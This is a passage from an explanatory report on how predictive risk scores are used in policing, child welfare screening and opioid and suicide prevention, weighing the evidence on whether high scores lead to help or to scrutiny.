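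Nobody has run a fair test in Chicago, which would randomly assign people with similar scores to a job offer, police contact or neither.

### Help and threat at the same meeting

Some police forces and researchers think police should combine help with threats. In focused deterrence, police identify a small group of people they believe are driving shootings. At a single meeting, often with community figures present, police warn these people of the penalties for further violence and offer them services.

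A and B illustrate the argument for this approach. They had the same score, but services were best for A and enforcement was best for B, who was in a feud. If a city that can't tell them apart makes both men the same conditional offer, what happens to each depends on what he does next. A can take the job and avoid the penalty, and B has a reason to stay out of the feud.

The best recent evidence comes from Baltimore. In *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale*, Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues (2026) studied a programme that began in the city's Western police district, one of the most violent areas in the country. They estimate that within 18 months, shootings and homicides there fell by about a third compared with similar Baltimore neighbourhoods, and did not rise elsewhere in the city. Arrests for serious violence rose sharply, but total arrests stayed flat, despite a common worry that such programmes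 work by arresting more people overall.

Kapustin and colleagues found signs that deterrence, imprisonment, services and the standing of the community messengers all contributed, but none explained most of the fall. The study can't show whether the services would have worked without the threat.

It also compares places rather than randomly chosen people, so another change in the Western district at the same time could account for part of the result. Citywide, Baltimore's homicide rate fell by roughly 60% between 2022 and 2025, but the rate over that period was only about 25% below what the researchers would have expected from a blend of other large cities, so much of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

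*Can Gun Violence be Deterred at Low Cost?* (Aboaba and Chalfin, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a randomised trial in New York. The trial tested group meetings for people on parole who had a conviction for a violent felony or an arrest involving a gun. Officials told them what sanctions they would face if they reoffended and offered them community resources. Gun violence did not fall, although parole violations dropped by 15%.

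The New York trial provides stronger evidence about its own programme than the Baltimore study does about Baltimore's, but it tested a much smaller intervention. The New York programme was a meeting, while police and services in Baltimore concentrated on the same people for many months. The two results are consistent if the meeting matters less than what police and service workers do afterwards. That would also explain why a visit from a Chicago commander, with little follow-up, might achieve nothing.

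Neither study supports sending threats to people because a model predicts they are likely to be shot. Baltimore picked people thought to be driving violence between groups, and New York picked people by their criminal records. In the earlier studies that Saunders and colleagues reviewed, police and community members chose the people by hand. Nearly all of those studies measured crime in an area and did not follow the individuals who were warned.

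Much also depends on what triggers the penalty. If only a new shooting does, A loses little by hearing the warning. Under the Chicago order, as the Office of Inspector General describes it, a later arrest was enough to expose someone to a harsher charge. If officers are already stopping a man more often because of his score, an arrest is much more likely than a shooting.

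## Child welfare: an investigation or an offer of support

In Chicago, the man likely to be shot was often also the man police feared. In child welfare, they are usually two people in one household, a child at risk and a parent the agency suspects of endangering the child. The child is given the score, but the parent is usually the one investigated or offered help.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses two separate models in child welfare. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect, and Hello Baby identifies parents of newborns to offer them help. Researchers at the same centre in New Zealand designed both models and trained them to predict much the same event, the removal of a child from home.

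### How a hotline call gets its score

Suppose a teacher calls the county's hotline about Mia, a seven-year-old who keeps coming to school hungry. Mia lives with her mother, Carla, and her older brother, Jay.

The score plays a part only when county staff can choose whether to investigate. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) explains that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. Staff can use their own judgement about reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The teacher's call is one of these, so the call screener can send an investigator to Carla's home or close the matter without a visit.

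The screener then runs the tool, which the county has used since August 2016. It pulls hundreds of items about each person involved from the county's data warehouse and computes a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The screener sees the highest score. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example from a version that ran two models for each child, one predicting removal and the other a new referral. The older child scored 12 and 15, the younger one 7 and 11, and the screener saw 15. The county later dropped the referral model, which was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect. With the removal model alone, the screener would have seen a 12 for the same family.

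For the highest scores, the default is an investigation. The county calls this a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener or a supervisor can decide against it. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default 61% of the time.

The scale is easy to misread. In a similar tool in Colorado, a score of 20 means a 48% chance that the county will remove the child within two years, but a score of 15 means only 14%, and a 1 means less than 0.5%. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports these figures and finds that staff seemed to discuss only the 1-to-20 score, although the screen also showed the percentage.

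Allegheny County DHS has also changed its description of what the score predicts. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years". An earlier version of the page described it as predicting removal from home. Harm and removal are different events, since a parent can harm a child who is never removed, and a court can order the removal of a child who would have been safe.

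Removal also depends on what the agency does, because agencies rarely remove a child without first investigating the family. In the Colorado tool, most of the predictive power comes from a household's past dealings with child protection. If an investigator visits Carla and finds nothing wrong, the record of the visit could still raise Mia's score the next time somebody calls.

In 2023, researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool. They argued that its designers had made policy choices that looked like technical ones. They objected to judging a whole household by one score, using records from jails and mental health services, and counting facts about a family's past that the family can never change.

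Suppose one child in ten scores high enough to trigger the default for the household. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with one child would have a 10% chance of triggering it and a household with four would have a 34% chance. Siblings' scores are usually close together, so the real difference is smaller, but it still counts against large families.

The designers' best answer to the complaint about removal is evidence from hospital records, which they did not have when they built the Colorado tool. Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. So the score predicts something about children's safety as well as what the agency will do.

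### The same prediction, used to offer help

Suppose Carla has another baby. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), she gets a postcard in hospital about the programme and another at home. She then has two weeks to opt out of the model online or by phone. If she does nothing, the county scores the baby, usually four to six weeks after the birth.

The model relies mostly on birth records, with additional data from child protection, homeless services and the justice system. It predicts whether a child will be removed from home before their third birthday. It uses 59 inputs, including birthweight and the mother's age, according to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, a retelling of a federal evaluation. Families who score 19 or 20 get a visit from a small team that offers help with needs such as rent, childcare and treatment. Those who score 17 or 18 hear from a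 neighbourhood family centre. At first only families who scored 20 qualified for the most intensive help, but the county found that families who scored 19 were much like them. The model's designers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020) had warned in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* that they would keep revising it.

The county estimates that the 5% of newborns with the highest scores include 54% of those it will later remove from their homes. About 20% of the babies flagged this way will be removed, so about 80 of every 100 flagged families are false positives. That error rate is tolerable for an offer of nappies and rent money, for the same reason that the city could offer mentors at a low cut-off.

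Many flagged mothers also need help themselves. The county found that flagged newborns were 14 times as likely as other newborns to face at least one of several hardships, including homelessness, a jail booking for the mother and the mother's death.

The county does not keep the scores, and it has promised that child welfare staff will never have access to them and that nobody will use them in an investigation. Allegheny County DHS's *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model* (2020), a script for outreach workers, tells parents that only the person who runs the model sees the results and that the outreach organisations get only names and contact details.

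The county admits to two gaps in these protections. A child welfare worker who learns that Carla takes part in Hello Baby may guess that she had a high score, though hospitals and other agencies also refer families. The law also requires the people who visit her to report any maltreatment they see. In its own document, the county answers "Possibly" to the question of whether using the services makes a report more likely. The offer is supportive, since Carla can refuse it without penalty, but accepting it carries a risk. If a visitor reports her, the call goes to the hotline, where a screener may run the other model.

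Consent is the weaker part of the design. NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes needless child removals, objects that families are in the programme unless they remember to opt out. It argues that Hello Baby fails the conditions that one of the county's ethics reviewers set for such an arrangement. Allegheny County DHS (2020) replied to the reviewers that a family can refuse the services after the model has scored it, and that families who opt out can get help by other routes. This answers the worry about being forced into a programme, but not the objection to the scoring itself.

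A parent who gets the phone call may not realise that the county used a risk score. Following the script, the caller first tells her that county staff looked at her records to see whether the programme "might be right for you". The caller mentions a prediction of future involvement with child welfare only if she asks a further question about how she got on the list. Since October 2023 the county has also used a second model that scores families as soon as a hospital refers them. That leaves no time for a two-week opt-out, so any choice about being scored has to be made at the hospital.

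### Who took the offer

Families flagged by Hello Baby are much more likely to be offered support than to use services. Lery and Benatar (2026) found in *Hello Baby* that staff had reached 79% of the families in the highest tier by 2023. Of those they reached, 41% enrolled, and 36% of those who enrolled used services such as case management or help with basic needs. Together, these rates imply that about 12 of every 100 flagged families used services. The county exceeded its target of enrolling 30%. The programme has also grown. Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports 1,830 newly enrolled high-risk families in 2024–25.

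Fear of the agency probably keeps some parents away from support. Allegheny County DHS (2023) reports that mothers with complex needs often hesitate to ask for help, especially if they think doing so could involve child welfare. One organisation that delivers Hello Baby told evaluators that it did not want families to see it as part of the county or of child welfare. The threat of an investigation therefore makes it harder to offer help, even when different people handle investigations and support.

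*Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) compares babies born after the programme began with those born earlier. Investigations and confirmed cases of maltreatment fell, which is encouraging for anyone worried that home visitors would generate more reports. But placements in foster care, the outcome the model predicts, did not clearly change.

The comparison is also weaker than the one the county planned. In its grant application, Allegheny County DHS (2020) said it would run a randomised trial. The evaluators instead compared the county with its own past, and the programme launched in September 2020, when the pandemic was changing how often teachers and doctors saw children.

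### When hotline staff can see a score

The best evidence on hotline scores comes from a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could look up a score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

The researchers then tracked the children through hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries, drug exposure, and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The total number of hospital visits did not clearly change,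 so it doesn't look as if parents simply stopped taking their children to hospital.

These results are useful but not overwhelming. Grimon and Mills named the six measures before the trial but did not say how they would combine them, and none of the six was statistically significant on its own at the usual 0.05 level. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10.

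Oddly, the teams that saw the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better in other ways. The children they left alone later came to less harm than the children left alone by teams without the score. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of children, compared with 6% for teams without the score. The score summarised a family's history but included nothing about the new allegation, and the teams' notes suggest that seeing it led them to discuss who had custody and what had changed since earlier reports.

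Using the score may also have spared some families a visit. Teams that didn't have the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. The gap nearly vanished when teams had the score, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because the whole trial included only 170 Black children.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have required teams to investigate the children with the highest scores, which Allegheny's default is meant to encourage. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score and only 0.1 above when they had one. Having the score did not lead teams to investigate more of the children who scored 20, so a rule would have added about as many visits with the score as without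 it. But the children left out came to much less harm when teams had the score, so Grimon and Mills expect that a rule would then have gained fairly little for the number of visits it added.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, lean the other way. They suggest that agencies could presume an investigation at high scores and require staff to give reasons for overriding it, because the score predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. But removal is what the designers trained the score to predict, while the staff were trying to apply a legal test to a new allegation. (Vaithianathan also led the team that designed the Allegheny tool.)

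The study used a technical limit in a western county's software, which could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data contain about 130,000 observations, one for each child on a report, but the main regressions use only 6,845. These suggest that the tool made teams less likely to follow up on reports with low and medium scores, made little difference at high scores, and had less effect over time.

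The direction of the effect depends on which cases the analysis includes. In a larger set of 12,243 observations from after the launch, morning teams followed up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were the same. The researchers also lacked reliable times for meetings held before the launch, so they could not check whether mornings and afternoons already differed. They report more removals within 75 days in cases where a team had used the tool (0.36% against 0.13%), but the difference is between roughly 16 children and 10.

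In Allegheny, researchers from Stanford University compared about 20,000 children from the 17 months up to March 2021 with about 31,000 from before the tool. When staff could choose whether to investigate a report, the chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points overall, falling for children with low scores and rising substantially for those with high ones. Removals from home within six months also fell, though the fall was smaller and statistically unclear for the abuse reports that the county must investigate. The later period overlaps with the first year of the pandemic, and the county changed other policies too, so these differences can't all be attributed to the tool.

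In its summary of that evaluation, the county stresses that racial gaps narrowed and lists two other studies with similar findings. One is an earlier version of the Colorado trial, which the county says found a statistically significant 56% reduction in the gap in hospital visits. Grimon and Mills have since corrected an error in one of their tests and now describe the reductions in health gaps as large but not distinguishable from zero.

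### Scores in investigations that are already open

Some agencies use a score only after an investigation has begun. The score then cannot prevent the first visit to a family, but it can affect whether the investigator confirms maltreatment. A confirmation can lead to anything from family counselling to the permanent loss of parental rights.

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) matched more than a million child welfare investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted risk-scoring tools. Confirmations of maltreatment fell by about 1% overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children and among low-risk children, did not change significantly among white children, and rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce the chance that an investigator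 would confirm maltreatment again later.

The most widely used of these tools flags a child whose estimated risk of another confirmed or investigated report within a year is above 50%. A caseworker then usually reviews the evidence in depth, and a supervisor reviews the file separately. Neither step offers the family support, though the closer review might clear a parent or implicate one.

New York City's child welfare agency uses a model of this kind, the Severe Harm Predictive Model, to choose open cases for extra review. According to Eiermann, it estimates the chance of physical or sexual abuse within 18 months and flags high-risk children to caseworkers and supervisors when they meet to plan what to do. Predicting this narrower outcome avoids some of the problems with predicting removal. But the immediate response is still a second look at a family already under investigation, and the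 people at the meeting decide whether that leads to counselling or court.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who could see a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, with little change for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, perhaps partly because parents had less opportunity to mistreat children who had been moved to foster care.

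### How workers read the number

The studies disagree partly because workers don't treat the score as an instruction. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If Mia scored 11, caseworkers might not mention it, but a score of 20 could change their discussion.

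Haim and Vaithianathan found something similar when they compared reports just above and just below the points where the screen display changed colour. Teams were more likely to follow up a report and to choose a formal investigation when it fell just above the change from orange to red, which marks the highest risk. Most of the other colour changes made no difference. Two families with almost the same estimated risk could therefore get different treatment because a designer had put a colour boundary between their scores.

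Cheng, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that newer hotline workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers, who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. Child welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so an agency that relies on experienced workers to overrule bad scores may have fewer of them each year.

### Services or scrutiny

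Averages over all families can hide what happens to those with high scores, so the table covers only them where the studies allow it.

| Study | Scrutiny | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny evaluation, hotline | More investigations | Fewer cases opened after an investigation, across all scores |
| Grimon and Mills, hotline | No more investigations | No overall increase, and apparently fewer prevention cases |
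| Haim and Vaithianathan, hotline | Little change, except at the red band | Not studied |
| Eiermann, open investigations | More confirmed maltreatment | Not studied |
| Baron and colleagues, open investigations | More foster placements | More services |

Only the Northampton trial found that high scores led to more services, and it found that they also led to more removals. In the Colorado trial, prevention cases seem to have shifted towards children with low scores. That might be sensible if children with high scores already had open cases, as many did, but one would expect the opposite shift if a high score worked as a request for help.

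Allegheny County's percentages imply that, of every 100 children in reports where staff had discretion, it investigated about 53 before the tool and 55 after. It opened a case for about 40% of those it investigated before the tool and 32% after. By this rough calculation, the number of children who got a case fell from about 21 to between 17 and 18, and the number whose families went through an investigation that didn't lead to a case rose from about 32 to 37.

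The tool probably did not cause most of the fall in case openings, since they fell almost as much after abuse reports, where staff did not use the score. But the fall mattered to families because for years the county offered most of its child welfare services only after opening a case, so a family that clearly needed help could go through an investigation and get none.

In 2023 the county began offering services such as transport and in-home support during investigations. It helped 1,759 families this way in 2024–25, and 78% of them never had a case opened. The county presents this as a large effect, but it has not compared these families with similar ones who got no help. About two-thirds of investigated children had no case opened anyway, according to the figures above.

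Some help still reached families faster through voluntary programmes than through an investigation. As of 2025, the county's housing specialists, who negotiate with landlords and arrange emergency rent, took referrals from Hello Baby, family centres and an early learning agency. A mother facing eviction could get a specialist if she had accepted a voluntary offer of support, but a child protection investigator who found she was about to lose her home could not refer her to one. The county planned to start taking referrals from child protection in 2026–27.

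### Does an investigation count as help?

Supporters of the scores begin their argument with cases in which children died. FREOPP, an American think tank, describes reviews after such deaths that find earlier referrals, police calls and emergency room visits, none alarming enough on its own to make anyone act. It cites a 2026 issue brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, which presents predictive models as an opportunity to improve child safety. FREOPP also argues for using these models to modernise child protection in its own report (Brodsky, 2026, in *Recognize*).

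The argument about scarce investigators is stronger than the one about deaths. American agencies receive about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. Grimon and Mills calculated from California data that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. If the number of visits is fixed, sending investigators to the right homes protects more children without troubling more parents.

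One reply is that warning signs look clearer after a death than before it, because the reviewers never see the many families with similar files whose children were not harmed. A hotline score also can't help a child whom nobody reports. In Allegheny, half the children who died or suffered serious injury from abuse or neglect had no earlier referral. The county gave this as a reason for creating Hello Baby.

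Critics see the investigation itself as a harm. An official questions the parents and children and looks around the home, and the family can't refuse the visit as it could refuse one from Hello Baby. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a confirmed allegation after a formal investigation usually puts a person on a state registry, which can bar them from certain jobs. An investigation is therefore coercive, even if the investigator also provides help such as groceries.

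A supporter can answer that a child cannot accept or refuse anything, and that a parent's right to refuse may be what keeps the child in danger. The Colorado trial gives some support to this answer. Children did better when teams chose more carefully whom to investigate, which would be surprising if investigations did no good. But the trial measured children's hospital visits, not effects on their parents. An investigation can protect Mia and still lead to Carla losing her job or her trust in the school that reported her.

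The other complaint is that poverty raises a family's score even when the children are not in danger. A family that pays for private counselling and never needs a shelter has few records in a county database. Allegheny replies that Hello Baby uses only data sources that cover everyone, not those limited to people on low incomes, and that untreated mental illness, addiction and violence between partners occur at every income level. This answers only part of the complaint, because the homelessness records may be complete but hardly any well-off family appears in them.

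The critics' fear is most justified where staff have the least freedom to depart from the score. In the Colorado trial, staff who saw the score did not investigate more low-income children. But when Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigated only the highest scorers, it selected significantly more low-income and Hispanic children than staff had, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them. Eiermann's finding about families on public assistance is consistent with that result.

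More agencies will soon have to make this choice. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that many are holding off on using the models because they doubt their data are clean enough. It also describes a pilot in Idaho that officials hope will cut unnecessary investigations and improve prevention services such as counselling for substance abuse. Those aims need separate responses, and a state that counts only investigations will not know whether its prevention services have improved.

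None of these studies randomly assigned families with the same score to an investigation or a voluntary offer, so nobody knows which would have helped Mia more. The Allegheny evaluation used the agency's own records and followed children for only six months, although the tool predicted removal within two years. The Colorado trial had independent hospital data, but only until June 2022, so children who entered late had only a few months of follow-up. Neither study tracked whether parents kept their jobs and homes, or whether they stopped asking teachers and doctors for help after an investigator visited.

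## Health care: overdose, suicide and violence scores

In health care, a coercive response can be as simple as turning a patient away, because she has usually come to ask for something. Ruth, a hypothetical 58-year-old, has taken opioid painkillers for years because of a damaged spine. After two operations this year, she had prescriptions from several surgeons, which she filled at several pharmacies. When she asks her doctor for a refill, he sees that she has a high overdose score. He could give her naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, or offer addiction treatment if she needs it, but he could also refuse to prescribe.

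### What goes into an overdose score

American states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and state law often requires doctors or pharmacists to check them. Many of them check through NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product that turns a patient's prescriptions into scores. The *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes two kinds of score, both ranging from 000 to 999.

Narx Scores, one each for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, compare a patient with everyone else in the state's database. Half the weight goes to dosage, and the rest to the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies, and the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlap. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions. A Narx Score measures how much medicine a patient has received and from how many places, and Ruth's operations would have raised hers. Because the score has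 no outcome label, it isn't a risk score in the sense used so far.

The company trained the Overdose Risk Score on a labeled outcome, death from an unintentional overdose. The training data covered over 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died this way and 500,000 patients, matched to them by age and sex, who were also using prescribed controlled drugs but had not died of an overdose. The score uses ten inputs, all from the prescription database. A 56-year-old man whose only recent prescription is for testosterone scores 320, mostly because of his age and sex.

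A history of taking medication for opioid addiction has the most weight of any input, at 30%. This is reasonable for predicting deaths, since addiction is dangerous. But a patient who gets treatment will score higher than one who hides the same addiction, and if high scores lead to refusals, the treated patient is worse off for having asked for help.

### How well the scores predict

Bamboo Health also tested the overdose score in a second state. The table shows the odds of an overdose death in each score band, relative to the lowest band.

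| Overdose Risk Score | State used for training | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 1 | 1 |
| 200–299 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 300–399 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 400–499 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| 500 and over | 182 to 841 | 4.8 |

In the second state, the score separated people below 200 from everyone else but did little more. The company points out that this test included only about 400 deaths, about 30 of them in the top band. Even so, the margin of error for that band runs from 2.8 to 8.7, far from the original figures.

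The manual also reports a precision of 73% for the score in the second state. Precision is normally the share of flagged people who went on to die, and 73% can't be right for real patients. The company's figures imply that the score flagged 75% of those who died and 27% of those who did not. With 400 deaths and 32,000 survivors, that makes 300 correct flags and 8,640 false positives, so about 3% of flagged people died. The published accuracy figures are consistent with each other only if the dead and the survivors are equally numerous, which never happens among real patients but might in a rebalanced test sample.

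In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the score from the company's published description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims, and got a precision between 1% and 32%. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome leaked into its model. But only about 1% of patients in the California data had the outcome, which probably explains part of the low precision, because precision falls when an outcome is rare. Wang and colleagues also had to use different labels, such as starting addiction medication, so their result doesn't show that the original model fails.

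Other overdose scores have similar trouble with rare events. Researchers checked a score from Epic, which makes medical record software, against the records of over 700,000 patients. According to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, 2,362 of them overdosed or received a diagnosis of opioid addiction, and the score had flagged 185 of those. The article also reports that 99.7% of the low-risk ratings were correct, but rating every patient low-risk would have been correct about as often.

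### From a high score to a refusal

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement at an Indiana hospital. She recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics," according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. If her memory is right, he refused because of the Narx Score, which measures past prescriptions and was not trained to predict overdoses. Another patient, Kathryn, lost her place at a medical practice after a high score, though the only other doctor she saw was her psychiatrist, according to a 2021 WIRED article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

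Two stories can't show how common this is, but according to KFF Health News, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned that prescription data had led medical practices to dismiss patients, who might then go without proper pain treatment. Rapid changes in dose can also increase the risk of withdrawal, depression and suicide. A refusal meant to prevent an overdose can therefore endanger the patient, especially if she turns to street drugs.

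Bamboo Health tells users that no score should be the sole justification for giving or withholding medicine. It also says that the overdose score doesn't predict whether a patient will die of an overdose, although the name suggests that it does. In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (2023), McElfresh, Chen and colleagues complained that marketing materials presented the score as a way to raise awareness, while user guides recommended specific actions for different score ranges. They also wrote that nobody had yet evaluated how the overdose score affected patients.

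Researchers are testing ways to pair such scores with help for patients. *CTN-0138* describes a trial in which pharmacists in a large retail chain will get a score along with guidance on dispensing naloxone, talking briefly with the patient about misuse, and handing the patient over to further care. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial of prompts to primary care doctors. Its main outcome is what the doctors prescribe, so success would not by itself mean fewer overdoses.

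### Why a doctor's own risk favours refusal

Suppose Ruth's doctor judges that refusing her wrongly would cost her 20, in pain and withdrawal, and that prescribing to someone who then overdoses would cost 80. By the usual cut-off rule he should refuse only if her risk is above 20%. Now suppose he counts only the cost to himself. A wrongful refusal might cost him 1, in an unpleasant conversation, while a death after he prescribed might cost him 99, in an investigation and the loss of his licence. His cut-off falls to 1%. (Both sums generously assume that refusing prevents the overdose.)

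The doctor has some reason to think this way because the database records the prescriptions he writes as well as the ones Ruth fills. If she overdoses, an investigator can see who prescribed her drugs and may ask why he ignored a high score. If he refuses to prescribe and she dies from fentanyl bought on the street, no prescription links him to her death.

Regulators and police can access the same prescription databases. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and prescription pain medication misuse* found that 13 of 25 states sent reports to licensing bodies without being asked and seven sent them to law enforcement. Bamboo Health says its overdose score is not for law enforcement, but police may still obtain the prescription records used to calculate it.

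States have different rules for police access to prescription monitoring data. The Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Resources for Law Enforcement PMP Requestors* tells police to bring a search warrant signed by a judge. Oregon required a court order, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that federal law overrides that requirement for the Drug Enforcement Administration, according to *Extent of State's Ability to Regulate Information Disclosures* (2018).

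Some companies also sell algorithms that flag doctors. Lesly Pompy, a pain and addiction specialist in Michigan, believes such systems played a part in the case against him. Officers raided his office in 2016, he lost his licence a year later, and in 2023 a jury acquitted him of every charge. KFF Health News also quotes a senior figure at the American Medical Association as saying that unreviewed algorithms had led to doctors losing their prescribing privileges without due process. Hearing such stories can make even doctors who care about their patients more cautious.

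*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), a study based on interviews with clinicians and observation in clinics, uses the term "contagion" for the way doctors' reputations and careers become tied to their patients' scores. It also finds that NarxCare merges the dangers of overdose and legal liability and the harm to society into one number, so a doctor looking at Ruth's score can't tell how much of his unease is about her. Some clinicians in the study rejected the scores and others found their own ways of working with them, but none could avoid them entirely.

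### The case for acting on a high score

More than 106,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2021, and most of those deaths involved an opioid. Without a shared database, Ruth's doctor might not know that a surgeon had already given her a sedative that is dangerous with her painkillers, so a doctor who ignored every warning would also be failing patients. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review, finds evidence that prescription databases can reduce harm from opioids, but also research linking the databases to more heroin overdoses.

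The strongest evidence for acting on a risk score comes from the Veterans Health Administration, the part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that provides health care to former members of the military. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) uses diagnoses, past overdoses and emergency visits, as well as prescriptions, to estimate a patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event within a year. Clinicians see the risk as a percentage, along with the main reasons for it and a list of protective steps. A team from several specialties must review the case of each patient in the top risk category.

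Between 2018 and 2020, the agency ran a randomised trial of the cut-off. All 140 medical centres started by reviewing patients in the top 1% of risk (scores above 16.6%), then extended the reviews to the top 5% (scores above 6.1%) on randomly chosen dates. The trial compared patients with scores between the two cut-offs, before and after their centre lowered the cut-off.

Extending the mandate raised the share of these patients who got a review from 4% to 30%. Their odds of dying within about four months were 22% lower under the mandate. That is a large effect, but it calls for caution because it depends on statistical adjustment, including for changes over time. The raw death rates were almost identical (6.9% with the mandate, 6.7% without). The researchers also added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun. Recorded overdoses, accidents and suicide-related events did not clearly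 change, perhaps because patients under closer review had more of their problems recorded.

Li, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, looked at the 10,685 patients in the trial who were on long-term opioid therapy. Under the mandate, the share who came off opioids was 11 percentage points lower, and the share who died was 3.3 points lower. Surprisingly, drawing attention to high-risk patients seems to have made doctors less likely to take them off opioids, perhaps because a team had to discuss how to treat the patient and a doctor no longer had to justify the prescription alone.

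Another analysis of the trial covered 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid addiction. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 74% higher under the mandate. Among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis and none afterwards, the odds were nearly six times as high, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 times. The physician Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too fast, with too little support available for newly diagnosed patients. The reviews may also have changed who got a diagnosis, which would make the two groups harder to compare.

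The trial supports carefully reviewing Ruth's case, but not refusing her at the pharmacy counter. Also, the tool it tested was STORM, which uses far more information about a patient than NarxCare does and comes with a duty to do something helpful.

### A phone call to veterans at risk of suicide

The VA built its suicide prevention programme, REACH VET, around outreach. A model trained on suicide deaths scores patients every month, and each facility flags the 0.1% with the highest scores. The original version used 61 predictors from health records, including diagnoses, medication, hospital visits and earlier suicide attempts. A coordinator alerts each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. The clinician and patient may then write a safety plan for what the patient will do in a crisis.

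*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017. By December 2018, they tried to contact 86% and reached about seven in ten of those.

The programme's effect is hard to judge because the model flags people when they are doing worst, and many would improve anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore measured how much flagged patients changed over six months, subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, and then subtracted the same gap from 2014–15, before the programme existed. The share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 6 points more among flagged patients than among those just below the cut-off, compared with 4 points more before the programme. The benefit was therefore 2 points, or 5 after adjusting for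 age and sex.

Psychiatric admissions also fell, by about 8 for every 100 people flagged. Some people fear that a suicide flag will put patients in a locked ward, because a clinician who phones a veteran and hears a plan to die that night may start an involuntary admission or send the police to his door. The evaluation counted all psychiatric admissions together, so it can't show whether involuntary ones rose or fell.

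The score alone would not justify detaining anyone, but it easily justifies a phone call. Before the programme, when nobody acted on the scores, 0.25% of the people it would have flagged died by suicide within six months. If the VA had detained 10,000 of them, 9,975 would have been people who were not going to kill themselves in that time.

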